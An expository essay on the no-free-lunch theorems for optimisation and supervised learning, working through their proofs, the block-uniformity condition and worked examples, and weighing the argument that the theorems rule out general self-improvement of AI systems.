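# No-free-lunch theorems and the argument against general self-improvement

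## What the theorems say and how they entered the debate on self-improvement

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about algorithms that search for good solutions or learn from examples. Each shows that all algorithms of a given kind perform equally well on average over a stated set of problems, usually every logically possible problem. A free lunch is a difference in average performance between two algorithms over a stated distribution of problems. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) contains the best-known of these results and had over 10,000 citations by summer 2020, according to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020). Most people who cite the theorems work on optimisation or machine learning. Some writers on artificial intelligence draw the much larger conclusion that a general intelligence cannot exist,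 and therefore neither can a machine that keeps making itself better at problems in general.

### Search and supervised learning

A baker wants to find which of the ten settings on her new oven gives the best loaf. She can bake a loaf at any setting and score its taste from 1 to 5, but she has no formula for predicting the score from the setting. In this search problem, the ten settings are the search space X, the five possible scores are the set of values Y, and the unknown rule f that links each setting to its score is the objective function. Each loaf baked at an untried setting is one evaluation of f. A search algorithm is a rule for picking the next setting, given the settings tried so far and their scores. One such algorithm, hill climbing, tries the neighbours of the current setting, moves to the best of them and repeats. Another picks untried settings at random.

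Wolpert and Macready compare algorithms by the number of distinct evaluations. They do not count repeat evaluations of a setting a method has already tried, and they exclude running time from their results. This matters for self-improvement because a program that rewrites itself to run ten times faster has improved in a way the theorems do not measure.

In supervised learning, the learner is given examples of a function and must fill in the rest. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Someone who has eaten six of the eight kinds has a training set of six labelled examples. A learning algorithm takes such a set and returns a guess at the target function, which assigns a label to every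 kind of bowl. A learner can label the six known kinds correctly by memorizing them, so Wolpert judges it by its off-training-set error, the error on inputs absent from the training data. Here those inputs are the two kinds the eater has never tasted.

Under the no-free-lunch theorem for search, any two search algorithms perform equally well after the same number of evaluations, averaged over all possible objective functions. Under the theorem for supervised learning, any two learning algorithms have the same expected off-training-set error, averaged over all possible target functions, at least when error is measured as the share of wrong answers.

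These averages include methods that nobody would use. Wolpert and Macready point out that, on this average, hill climbing is no better at finding a maximum than hill descending or random search. For learning, Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data, testing several methods on it and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method that does worst, has the lower expected error on as many targets as cross-validation does.

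### Priors and inductive bias

The set of "all possible functions" is large even for one oven. Ten settings with five possible scores each allow 5^10 = 9,765,625 different objective functions. The scores of neighbouring settings differ by at most one point in only 39,371 of these, about one in 250. Most of the others are a jumble, and each jumble has the same weight in the theorem's average as a smooth curve.

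A prior over problems, P(f), is the probability given to each possible problem before the learner sees any data. The uniform prior makes every possible function equally likely. Suppose the baker has scored 2, 3 and 4 at three neighbouring settings. Under the uniform prior, the next setting is as likely to score 1 as 5, so she has learned nothing about it from the first three loaves. A real baker would expect the scores to keep rising, or at least not collapse. That expectation is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the data equally well.

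Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give an example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the observed values are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The rule f(x) = x fits these points and gives f(0) = 0. The remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 also fits them, but gives f(0) = 9. In all, 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them take each possible value at 0. The data therefore do not favour 0 over 9, and the natural preference for 0 comes from the person guessing.

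How well an algorithm can expect to do then depends on how its bias fits the prior. Write a for the algorithm and m for the number of evaluations. The probability of any particular result, say finding a loaf that scores 5, is

P(result | a, m) = Σ_f P(f) × P(result | f, a, m).

The sum runs over all possible functions f, and each term is a product of two factors. One is the prior P(f), which describes how likely f is in the world and doesn't depend on the algorithm. The other describes how the algorithm behaves on f, however likely f is. Wolpert and Macready call an algorithm "aligned" with the prior when both factors tend to be large for the same functions. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Years of research have produced algorithms aligned with the tours that researchers care about, though nobody has written down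 the prior. When P(f) is uniform, it comes out of the sum as a constant, and by the theorem the remaining sum is the same for every algorithm.

Wolpert and Macready, who proved the theorems, say that the problems a practitioner faces certainly do not have a uniform prior, and Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions. But they warn that the mere fact that problems have some structure is no reason to choose one algorithm over another. The practitioner has to know what the structure is and build it into the choice. In support, they show that all algorithms again perform equally well when averaged over all possible priors instead of all possible functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the question up a level, since giving all priors equal weight also needs justification. That reply seems right, but the warning still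 holds. Anyone who defends an algorithm on the ground that the world is not random must still explain how it is not random and why the algorithm suits that structure.

### From Hume to 1997

The worry behind the learning theorem is much older than computers. David Hume argued in 1739–40, in a passage quoted on Martin Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, that however constantly we have seen two things go together, we have no reason to infer anything about objects outside our experience. The sun has risen every day so far, but this does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow. Nelson Goodman added in 1954 that even someone assured that induction works would not know how to do it, because past data always fit several patterns that disagree about the future. The cubic rule that gives 9 at 0 is one such pattern.

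Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace part of the mathematics to George Boole's 1854 observation that some uniform priors make learning impossible. If each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the others, the colours drawn so far don't help predict the next one. In machine learning, Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without bias cannot generalise.

Wolpert had published an early version of his learning theorem by 1992. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that at that stage he claimed only that reasoning alone cannot rule out a "maximum-entropy universe", one as disordered as possible. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, drew on Wolpert's work and brought the result to a wider audience as a conservation law, which states that whatever a learner gains over chance in some situations, it loses in equal measure elsewhere. Rao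 and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted the law as true but objected that it adds up performance over all targets regardless of how probable each one is. They argued that such a total is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Much of the later dispute repeats Schaffer's claim and this objection to it.

In February 1995, Wolpert and Macready extended the work from learning to search. Their Santa Fe Institute report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, proved that all algorithms searching for an extremum of a cost function (their term for the objective function) perform the same when averaged over all cost functions. Wolpert credits the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. In the report, the phrase means that an algorithm performs only as well as the knowledge about the cost function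 that has gone into it. Wolpert's full treatment of learning followed in 1996 in two papers. The first showed that, under its conditions, no algorithm is better than another on average, which in 1992 had been only a possibility that no one could rule out. The second covered the ways in which algorithms do differ before any data is seen. The journal version of the search theorems appeared in 1997, with a further theorem for objective functions that change during the search.

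### The argument against self-improvement

General self-improvement means that a system repeatedly improves its own ability across a broad range of problems. For example, a system would qualify if it repeatedly rewrote its own learning methods and each time became better at chess, chemistry and contract law. A chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself does not qualify, because it improves at only one task.

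The theorems came into this debate by way of a neighbouring claim. As AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, describes it, some people have argued that the theorems make fully general intelligence impossible, so that worries about artificial general intelligence are overblown. It takes one more step to reach self-improvement, and the whole argument then fits in three lines:

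1. No algorithm beats another when performance is averaged over all problems.
2. So no algorithm is general: what it gains on some problems it loses on the others.
3. So no system can improve itself in general, since each new version is only another algorithm.

The argument still applies if a self-improving system rewrites itself cleverly, for example by producing several candidate successors, testing them and keeping the best. Wolpert makes the equivalent point about cross-validation. A scientist who follows a fixed rule for choosing among learning methods is, for the purposes of the theorem, one more learning algorithm, because the rule and the methods together form a single mapping from data to guesses. A program that tests and rewrites itself in response to data is also a single mapping, fixed by the program it started with. Its average performance over all possible problems therefore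 equals that of a program that never changes, or of one that always keeps its worst successor.

The argument can fail earlier, at the words "all problems". Line 1 is a theorem when they mean every possible function, weighted equally. "General" in line 2 must then have the same sense, which is not how people ordinarily use the word. Suppose the baker finds a method that does much better on the 39,371 smooth dials and somewhat worse on the nine million others. She has gained nothing by the standard of line 2, but she has gained nearly everything she could want if the ovens people actually sell have smooth dials. The losses can also be small. Wolpert and Macready note that one algorithm may beat another badly on some functions and never lose badly to it on any, provided that it loses by a little on a great many. Algorithms with equal averages can therefore have very uneven patterns of success,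 and whether an uneven pattern counts as general ability depends on which problems come up.

The argument also depends on the less obvious fixed-distribution assumption, that the distribution of problems is set in advance and does not depend on the learner. By the rules of probability, each term in the sum given earlier is multiplied by P(f | a, m), the probability of meeting problem f given algorithm a and m evaluations. In their 1995 report, Wolpert and Macready replace this with P(f), noting that the cost function does not depend on the algorithm or the number of evaluations. Wolpert makes the same substitution in 2020, between two lines of one equation. Even the 1997 theorem for changing objective functions keeps the assumption, because the functions change on a schedule that the algorithm's choices do not affect.

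The assumption is harmless for a baker with one oven, because the dial works the same way whatever method she uses to explore it. But suppose she owns several ovens, sells the ones on which her method does badly, and buys more of the kind on which it does well. Her average score rises although her method has not changed. The count over all 9,765,625 functions is still correct, but she can no longer use it to predict how well she will do, because the functions she meets now depend on her choices.

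## The theorem for search and the exact condition under which it holds

### The setting and the proof

The search theorem concerns functions f from a finite search space X to a finite set of values Y. Wolpert and Macready note that every optimisation program on a digital computer meets this restriction, because the computer stores even real numbers in 32 or 64 bits. The algorithm starts with no data and picks a first point x₁. It receives the value f(x₁), uses it to pick a second point x₂, and continues in this way without revisiting any point. After m evaluations it has a sequence of values y₁, …, yₘ. Its performance is any number computed from this sequence, such as the best value so far.

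The algorithm learns about f only by evaluating it, which is why people call such methods black-box search. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also use knowledge of how f works internally. Wolpert and Macready leave out branch and bound, a standard technique that rules out whole groups of candidates after examining partial solutions, because it relies on knowing the cost of those partial solutions.

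The 1997 theorem covers any two algorithms a and b, any number of evaluations m and any sequence of values:

Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, b).

Both sums run over all |Y|^|X| possible functions, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets. If the algorithms are deterministic, each term is 0 or 1, so the theorem means that a produces the sequence on exactly as many functions as b does (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*).

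The proof consists of computing that count. Algorithm a has no data at the start, so its first point x₁ is the same for every function, and f can produce the sequence only if f(x₁) = y₁. The value y₁ then determines the second point x₂, and f must satisfy f(x₂) = y₂. Each further step fixes the value of f at one new point, because the algorithm never revisits a point. After m steps, f is fixed at m points and can take any value at the other |X| − m, so exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions produce the sequence. This number depends only on |X|, |Y| and m, so every algorithm produces every sequence equally often, and any average computed from the sequences is the same for all algorithms. Running a randomized algorithm is equivalent to choosing a deterministic one at random, so it has the same average too.

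The baker's oven has ten settings, and each gives a loaf one of five possible scores. Suppose she bakes two loaves at different settings. Of the 9,765,625 possible dials, 5⁸ = 390,625 give her a 3 and then a 5, and the same number give her any other pair of scores. This holds whichever setting she tries first, and whether or not her second choice depends on the first score.

McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, repeats Culberson's illustration of this. Drawing a function uniformly at random is equivalent to rolling a die for each value when the algorithm first visits that point. If the oven rolls a five-sided die whenever the baker tries a new setting, choosing settings cleverly can't help her. The chance that three loaves all score below 5 is (4/5)³, or about 51%, whatever method she uses. Wolpert and Macready propose such figures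 as a minimum standard. If an algorithm's best result improves no faster than this on a real problem, the result is no evidence that the algorithm suits that problem.

### Four points and one target

A smaller case shows which functions each search does better or worse on. Suppose X has four points, and a function assigns 1 to one of them and 0 to the rest. There are four such functions. The table compares how many evaluations a forward scan, a backward scan and a search in the order 2, 3, 1, 4 need to find the 1.

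| Position of the target | Forward scan | Backward scan | Order 2, 3, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Point 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Point 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Point 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Average over all four | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average over points 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Any search order finds the target on the first step for one function, the second step for another, and so on, which makes the average (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 steps. An algorithm that chooses each point based on earlier values does no better, because those values are all zeros until it finds the 1, so it has nothing to adapt to.

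Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the general formula. If n of the |X| points are targets, every non-repeating algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations on average to find the first one. The n targets divide the other |X| − n points, in the order searched, into n + 1 stretches, whose average lengths are equal by symmetry. The search has to get through the first stretch, of average length (|X| − n)/(n + 1), and then take one more step to reach a target. For one target among a million points, every such algorithm needs about 500,000 evaluations on average, so they all perform equally and very poorly.

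The last row of the table gives the averages when the target is always at point 1 or point 2. The forward scan now needs 1.5 evaluations and the backward scan 3.5. Each scan still takes 10 evaluations in total over all four functions, but the forward scan uses 3 of them on the two functions that can occur, while the backward scan uses 7.

Wolpert's formula for performance under an arbitrary prior, Σ_f P(f) × P(result | f, a, m), covers every case between these two. It is an inner product of two lists, one for the prior and one for the algorithm, each with one entry per function. The formula multiplies matching entries and adds the products. If the result is "finds the target within two evaluations", the forward scan's list is (1, 1, 0, 0), the backward scan's is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the list for the order 2, 3, 1, 4 is (0, 1, 1, 0). Under the uniform prior (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), all three score ½. If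 the target tends to be near the start, with prior (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), they score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5.

The theorem requires each algorithm's list to contain exactly two ones. Wolpert and Macready interpret this geometrically, treating each list as a vector in a space with one dimension per function. All the algorithms' vectors have the same length and make the same angle with the vector for the uniform prior, so they lie on a cone around it. They differ only in which direction they tilt away from the cone's centre. If the actual prior is also off-centre, the best algorithm is the one whose vector makes the smallest angle with it.

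### Closure under permutation

All algorithms tied on the four functions in the four-point example, so the theorem doesn't need every possible function. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tabulated all 16 two-valued functions on four points against all 24 fixed orders of visiting the points. Sroka's searches looked for a 0 instead of a 1, and the one function without a 0 counted as four evaluations. Every order needed a total of 30 evaluations across the 16 functions.

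This total follows from the hitting-time formula. The four functions with a single 0 contribute 4 × 2.5 = 10, the six with two 0s contribute 6 × 5/3 = 10, the four with three 0s contribute 4 × 5/4 = 5, and the two constant functions, each its own group, contribute 1 and 4. Every order has the same total within each of these five groups, so every order has the same total over all 16 functions.

All algorithms tie on each group because the group is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the points of X in any way turns each function in the group into a function that is also in the group. For example, if we write each function as a list of its four values, the set {1000, 0100, 0010, 0001} is closed, because shuffling the points only moves the single 1. If we add only 1100, the set is no longer closed, because shuffles of 1100 such as 1010 are missing. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose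 and Whitley proved what people now call the sharpened theorem. If every function in a set F is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally on F under every performance measure if and only if F is closed under permutation.

The "if" half follows from Culberson's picture with a small change. Drawing a function at random from one of these groups is like shuffling a deck of cards and dealing one face down onto each point. The algorithm can turn the cards over in any order. The remaining cards are in random order whatever the earlier ones were, so no choice of the next card is better than another. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) adds that this holds even for a searcher who knows how many of the untested points take each value. If the baker knew that exactly two of her ten settings give a 5, she would still have no reason to try one setting before another.

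A closed set can be far smaller than the set of all functions and still contain mostly jumbled functions. Suppose the baker knows that each score from 1 to 5 occurs at exactly two settings. The ten scores can be arranged on the dial in 113,400 ways, and these form a closed set. Neighbouring scores differ by at most one point in only 48 of them. Knowing only which scores occur gives no search method an advantage, because the theorem still applies. It stops applying if she also believes that her oven is one of the 48.

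### Block uniformity

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley's condition assumes that every function in the set is equally likely. Igel and Toussaint removed this assumption in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (2004). McDermott reports that Streeter and English, among others, proved the same result independently. Two functions belong to the same group if they take each value equally often. For two values on four points, this gives the five groups already described, of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 functions. A prior is block uniform if any two functions in the same group have the same probability. All algorithms perform equally under every performance measure if and only if the prior is block uniform.

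The groups themselves may have any probabilities. Suppose that each of the four points independently has the value 1 with probability 0.1. The function 0000 then has probability 0.9⁴ and 1111 has probability 0.1⁴, so 0000 is 6,561 times as likely. This prior is far from uniform, but it is still block uniform because any two functions with equally many 1s are equally likely, and so no search algorithm beats any other. Wolpert and Macready had already pointed out in 1997 that independent priors of this kind give no-free-lunch results.

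If the prior is block uniform, all algorithms have the same expected performance within each group, because each group is closed under permutation. Their overall expected performance is a weighted sum of these equal values, so it is also the same. For the converse, suppose that a prior is not block uniform, so that some function f has probability 0.3 and a shuffled version of it, g, has probability 0.1. Algorithm a reads all the points in their usual order, and algorithm b reads them in the shuffled order for which g yields the sequence that a gets from f. Let the performance measure be 1 for this sequence and 0 for any other. Algorithm a scores 1 only when the function is f, and b only when it is g, so their expected scores are 0.3 and 0.1. Algorithm a therefore outperforms b on average under this prior, which is a free lunch.

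The construction shows how little the theorem guarantees once block uniformity fails. It produces one pair of algorithms that differ under one performance measure that nobody would care about. Marshall and Hinton (2009) make this complaint about the sharpened theorem in *Beyond No Free Lunch*. They argue that because the theorem makes such a strong claim about when algorithms tie, it guarantees little when they don't. If most algorithms still perform alike, a better one could be very hard to find.

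Closure is required for all algorithms to tie, but two particular algorithms can tie on a much smaller set of functions that is not closed. For example, with one target at either point 1 or point 4, the forward and backward scans both average 2.5 evaluations, while an algorithm that tries point 1 and then point 4 averages 1.5. McDermott describes how Whitley and Rowe construct such sets for any chosen group of algorithms, and he notes that nobody has shown that the problems in them are of practical interest.

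### Whether real problems meet the condition

Igel and Toussaint argue by counting that real problems almost certainly fall outside the theorem. A closed set must include or exclude each group as a whole. With four points and two values there are five groups, which give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty closed sets out of 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets of functions, or 0.05%. The proportion falls extremely fast as the search space grows. With eight points and two values, their formula gives 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷, or roughly 4 in 10⁷⁵. They conclude that the theorem almost certainly does not apply to the subset of functions someone cares about, provided that the subset is a uniformly random one.

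The argument fails because it assumes that a set of functions is drawn uniformly from all such sets, and real problems do not arise that way. McDermott, following Whitley and Watson, objects that any particular set of problems, including the set people actually want to solve, has a vanishingly small chance of coming up in such a draw. He makes the same objection to Igel and Toussaint's later claim that a randomly chosen prior has probability zero of being block uniform. Both claims are mathematically correct, but both replace one unrealistic uniform distribution with another.

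Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, which doesn't depend on counting. In most real search problems, some points are neighbours and others are not, and the functions that come up reflect this in some way. Their paper *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* proves that two common restrictions of this sort are incompatible with closure under permutation.

One is a limit on steepness, meaning the largest change in value between neighbouring points. Suppose that a set of dials includes one whose scores range from 1 to 5, and that no dial in the set changes by more than 3 points between neighbouring settings. Some shuffle of that dial's settings puts a setting that scores 1 next to one that scores 5, so the shuffled dial changes by 4 points in one step. This breaks the limit, so the shuffled dial isn't in the set, and the set is not closed. The argument works for any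 steepness limit smaller than the widest range of values on any single dial in the set.

The other restriction limits the number of local minima, which are points with lower values than all their neighbours. Two functions that take the same values equally often are always shuffles of one another, so a closed set that contains a function must also contain the most jagged rearrangement of its values. Any rule that forbids the most jagged rearrangements therefore breaks closure.

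We can calculate how much this is worth for four points at the corners of a square, where corners are neighbours if they share a side. Of the 16 two-valued functions, only the two checkerboards, with 0s at one pair of opposite corners and 1s at the other, have the maximum of two local minima. Suppose the checkerboards never occur and the other 14 functions are equally likely. A search for a 0 that goes round the square needs 27 evaluations in total over the 14 functions, while one that tries a corner and then the opposite corner needs 26. The second search does better because, when there are exactly two 0s, they are now always neighbours, so any pair of opposite corners must include one of them. This free lunch saves an average of one evaluation in every 14 searches.

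The travelling salesman problem is a practical example. McDermott cites proofs by Igel and Toussaint and by Koehler that common problem types, including this one, do not form closed sets. He says some writers have concluded the opposite because they confused shuffling the cities with shuffling the tour lengths. Relabelling the cities on a map gives another travelling salesman problem, so the set of such problems survives shuffles of the cities. Closure would require it to survive every shuffle of the tour lengths among the tours. With ten cities there are 181,440 different tours, and their lengths are related, because two tours that share eight of their ten roads can differ in length only by the remaining two. An arbitrary shuffle would give these tours unrelated lengths, which no map could produce.

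### What follows from a non-uniform prior

The theorem holds unless the prior favours some arrangements of the same values over others. People often dismiss the theorem as irrelevant because real problems are not uniformly distributed. Wolpert and Macready accept that they are not, but this alone is not enough to dismiss the theorem, because a prior can be very uneven and still be block uniform, as the example with the factor of 6,561 showed. The restrictions on steepness and local minima give good reason to think that real priors do favour some arrangements over others.

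If the condition is violated, it follows only that algorithms can differ. Igel and Toussaint write that violating it does not lead to a free lunch but "ensures the possibility of a 'Free Appetizer'", a phrase from the title of a 1999 paper by Droste, Jansen and Wegener. The square without checkerboards fits this description well.

The four-point example also illustrates Wolpert's warning that structure alone doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. Someone who learns that the target is more likely to be at one end, but not which end, knows that the prior is not block uniform. They still can't choose between the forward and the backward scan, and if they guess wrong they will do worse than a random search. By symmetry, an even average over all possible priors gives each function the same mean probability. Each algorithm therefore does as well in Wolpert's average over priors as it would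 under the uniform prior, so all algorithms tie.

Wolpert and Macready require anyone who wants to justify their choice of algorithm to be able to state the structure. McDermott agrees that the algorithm has to embody the structure but thinks this can happen without anybody describing it. Researchers vary their methods and keep the ones that seem to work. After decades of this, he argues, general-purpose methods such as hill climbing with restarts may already be specialised to the broad and ill-defined set of problems that people care about.

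The two positions are compatible because an algorithm can perform well even if no one can prove in advance that it will. In the inner-product formula, performance depends on the algorithm and the prior, not on what anyone knows. If hill climbing is well aligned with the real prior, it performs well whether or not its designers can explain why. Wolpert demands a justification, which trial and error does not fully provide, because expecting a method's past success to continue is itself an assumption about the prior. A self-improving system that selects its successors by testing them would be in the same position. The theorem does not prevent it from getting better at the problems it meets, but it rules out a guarantee of improvement that makes no assumption about those problems.

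McDermott also points out, against a common misreading, that the theorem applies to functions on one fixed search space. Planning a delivery route and fitting a formula to data have different search spaces, so an algorithm that does well at the first need not do badly at the second. It must do badly on other functions over the same set of routes, but nearly all of these assign values to routes in a jumbled way that no map would produce. As far as the theorem goes, a single method could therefore beat random search in every practical field and, in each field, do worse on functions that never come up.

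McDermott grants that all these search spaces fit inside a single enormous one, to which the theorem would apply, but argues that it would constrain only algorithms designed to run on that space. Combining the spaces also wouldn't restore the argument against general ability. The functions that offset an algorithm's gains elsewhere would still almost all lack structure, and whether they matter would again depend on the prior.

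### Fixed measures, repeated visits and continuous domains

Block uniformity is the exact condition for all algorithms to tie under every performance measure. Under a single measure, they may tie in more cases. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) discusses Griffiths and Orponen's result that all algorithms can tie on sets of functions that are not closed under permutation when performance is the largest value among the first k evaluations.

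An example is the set of three equally likely functions 012, 120 and 201, each written as a list of its values on three points. The set is not closed under permutation, because 021 is missing. The first evaluation returns 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability at any point, so all algorithms tie on the best value found after one evaluation.

If the measure is instead the number of evaluations needed to find the 2, any fixed order takes 2 on average, because the 2 is equally likely to be at each point. An algorithm that adapts to the values it sees can average (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.67, because the value at the first point identifies the function and lets the algorithm find the 2 by its second try. Everitt and colleagues observe more generally that under particular measures like this one, adaptive algorithms may differ even when all the fixed orders tie. On the closed set of all six arrangements,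 the same adaptive algorithm would gain nothing, because the first value would leave both arrangements of the other two values equally likely.

The theorem also assumes that algorithms never revisit a point, or that repeats are not counted. If repeats count, algorithms differ in average performance even under the uniform prior. In the four-point example, guessing at random with no memory of past guesses takes 4 evaluations on average to find the target, compared with 2.5 for any search without repeats. Marshall and Hinton prove more generally that, on any set of problems with any prior, a randomly chosen order without repeats is expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen algorithm that revisits points. Their result holds for any performance measure that depends only on the distinct values seen and never falls as more are seen.

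A program that starts recording the points it has tried, so that it can avoid repeating them, therefore improves in expectation, with no assumption about its problems. This is a small exception to the claim that no change to an algorithm helps on average over all problems. A system can make this improvement only once, because afterwards its search has no repeats to remove.

Marshall and Hinton also conclude, more pessimistically, that if an algorithm that revisits points beats plain enumeration on one set of problems, we should expect it to do worse than enumeration on any other set whose relationship to the first is unknown. Their proof treats success on the first set as no evidence about the second. That would be right if we knew the two sets were unrelated, but Marshall and Hinton assume only that we don't know how they are related. Someone who thinks it fairly likely that the sets share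 some structure could reasonably expect part of the success to carry over.

The remaining case is continuous search spaces, such as the positions of a dial that turns smoothly. Auger and Teytaud argued that no-free-lunch theorems do not exist there. Alabert and colleagues found exceptions, but not useful ones. All algorithms tie on a random function if its values at different points are independent and follow the same probability distribution. They also tie if the function has the same random value everywhere, since there is nothing to search for. If the function must also have finite variance and be measurable, a technical condition that makes it possible to take averages over X, all algorithms tie only in the constant case.

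McDermott reports that Rowe and colleagues dispute Auger and Teytaud's conclusion. Rowe and colleagues argue that the negative result comes from stating the question in terms of probability, and that a version of the theorem holds in the continuum. McDermott doesn't take a side, partly because search algorithms in practice run on machines with finitely many states. For the same reason, a self-improving program isn't exempt from the theorem just because its domain is nominally continuous. It searches a finite number of settings, even if there are 2⁶⁴ of them, so whether the theorem applies still depends on whether the prior is block uniform.

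## The theorem for supervised learning

A search algorithm chooses which points to look at next, whereas a supervised learner takes whatever examples it receives and has to guess the labels of the remaining points. The theorem for supervised learning has an even shorter proof than the theorem for search.

### The counting proof

Suppose there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the correct labels of m inputs. A function fits the data if it gives those m labels. It can give any of the k labels to each of the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit. If we fix the label of one unseen input, n − m − 1 inputs remain free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions give that input the chosen label. This is 1/k of the fitting functions, whichever label we choose.

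Any guess at an unseen input is therefore right for one in k of the functions that fit the data. If all functions are equally likely, every learner has an expected error of (k − 1)/k at that input, which is one half when there are two labels. No learner can do better, because the functions that fit all produce the same training data and so can't be told apart. Since this holds for every training set, it also holds on average over training sets.

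All learners have the same distribution of scores across the possible functions, as well as the same average. Someone who has eaten six of the eight kinds of oatmeal has four possible functions left. Any guess about the two untried kinds gets both right for one function, one right for two functions and neither right for the last. Sterkenburg and Grünwald extend the result to noisy labels, where the same kind of oatmeal is tasty on some days and not on others. For each kind, the uniform prior then treats every probability between 0 and 1 that it is tasty as equally likely.

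In the example of Ebtekar and colleagues, there are 19 inputs and 19 labels, and the observations f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 fit both f(x) = x and a cubic. Considering fewer functions doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the learner allows only polynomials of degree three or less, taking remainders after division by 19. Only 19 of these 130,321 polynomials fit the observations, but each gives a different value at 0, so the data still don't favour any value there.

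A smaller class does settle the question. There are 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀, and only f(x) = x fits. Ebtekar and colleagues construct a rival class, also of 361 functions, from the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Only one of these fits, the cubic that gives 9 at 0. The two fitting functions agree only at 4, 8 and 11, so if one is the target, a learner that picks the other is wrong on all 16 unseen inputs. Most people would choose the line because it is simpler, but each class has 361 functions and exactly one that fits, so counting gives no reason to prefer the simpler one.

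### Off-training-set error and the choice of loss

The theorem fails if the test can include inputs from the training data. Suppose the eight kinds of oatmeal are equally likely to appear in the test. A learner that memorizes its six labels and guesses the other two has an expected error of 2/8 × 1/2 = 12.5%. A learner that reverses the six known labels and guesses the other two has an expected error of 87.5%. Memorizing has the lower average error over all targets only because the learner can repeat labels it has already seen. Wolpert uses off-training-set error to remove this advantage, just as he ignores repeat visits in search.

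Most of learning theory instead uses the ordinary error, which covers all inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that off-training-set error is not clearly the better measure when labels are noisy, because the learner still has something to estimate about inputs it has already seen. In large problems, the choice of measure hardly matters. They cite a bound for inputs described by d yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely. After N examples, the two expected errors differ by at most N/2^d. With 40 features and a million examples, the difference is less than one in a million. The theorem is therefore not just a quirk of how Wolpert measures error.

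The theorem depends on the loss function, which scores each guess against the true label. Under the uniform prior, the expected loss of a guess is the average of its losses against all k labels. If this average is the same for every guess, all learners have the same expected loss. Zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, meets this condition because every guess is wrong for k − 1 of the k labels.

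Squared loss does not meet this condition, because its average over the possible labels depends on the guess. If the labels are scores from 1 to 5, always guessing 3 gives an average loss of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, while always guessing 1 gives 6. Wolpert accepts that losses of this kind allow distinctions between algorithms before any data arrive.

The theorem also fails for logarithmic loss, where the learner gives a probability to each label and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. With two labels, a 50:50 forecast always has a loss of 1 bit. A 90:10 forecast has a loss of 0.15 bits if the favoured label is right and 3.32 bits if it is wrong, an average of 1.74. The 50:50 forecast therefore does better on average over all possible targets. If the loss is instead the probability placed on the wrong label, both forecasts have an average loss of 0.5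 and the theorem holds again, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note.

A learner gets these free lunches by hedging, not by learning from the data. Under the uniform prior, the training data carry no information about unseen labels, so a learner's average loss depends on how often it makes each guess and not on which data led to it. Wolpert similarly says that, even for squared loss, any algorithm is equivalent on average to a "randomized" version of itself.

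### Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation

Wolpert imagines two scientists, A and B, who choose from the same set of learning algorithms. A uses cross-validation, and B uses anti-cross-validation, which keeps the algorithm that tested worst. Each scientist follows a fixed rule that turns data into guesses, so by the theorem they perform equally well on average.

We can check this with the oatmeal. Suppose one candidate algorithm calls every kind tasty, the other calls none tasty, and the scientists have eaten six of the eight kinds. If five were tasty, A predicts that the other two kinds are tasty and B predicts that they aren't. A does better if both are tasty, B does better if neither is, and otherwise they tie. If A and B choose the same algorithm when three of the six kinds were tasty, then A does better on 44 of the 256 targets, B does better on 44, and they tie on 168.

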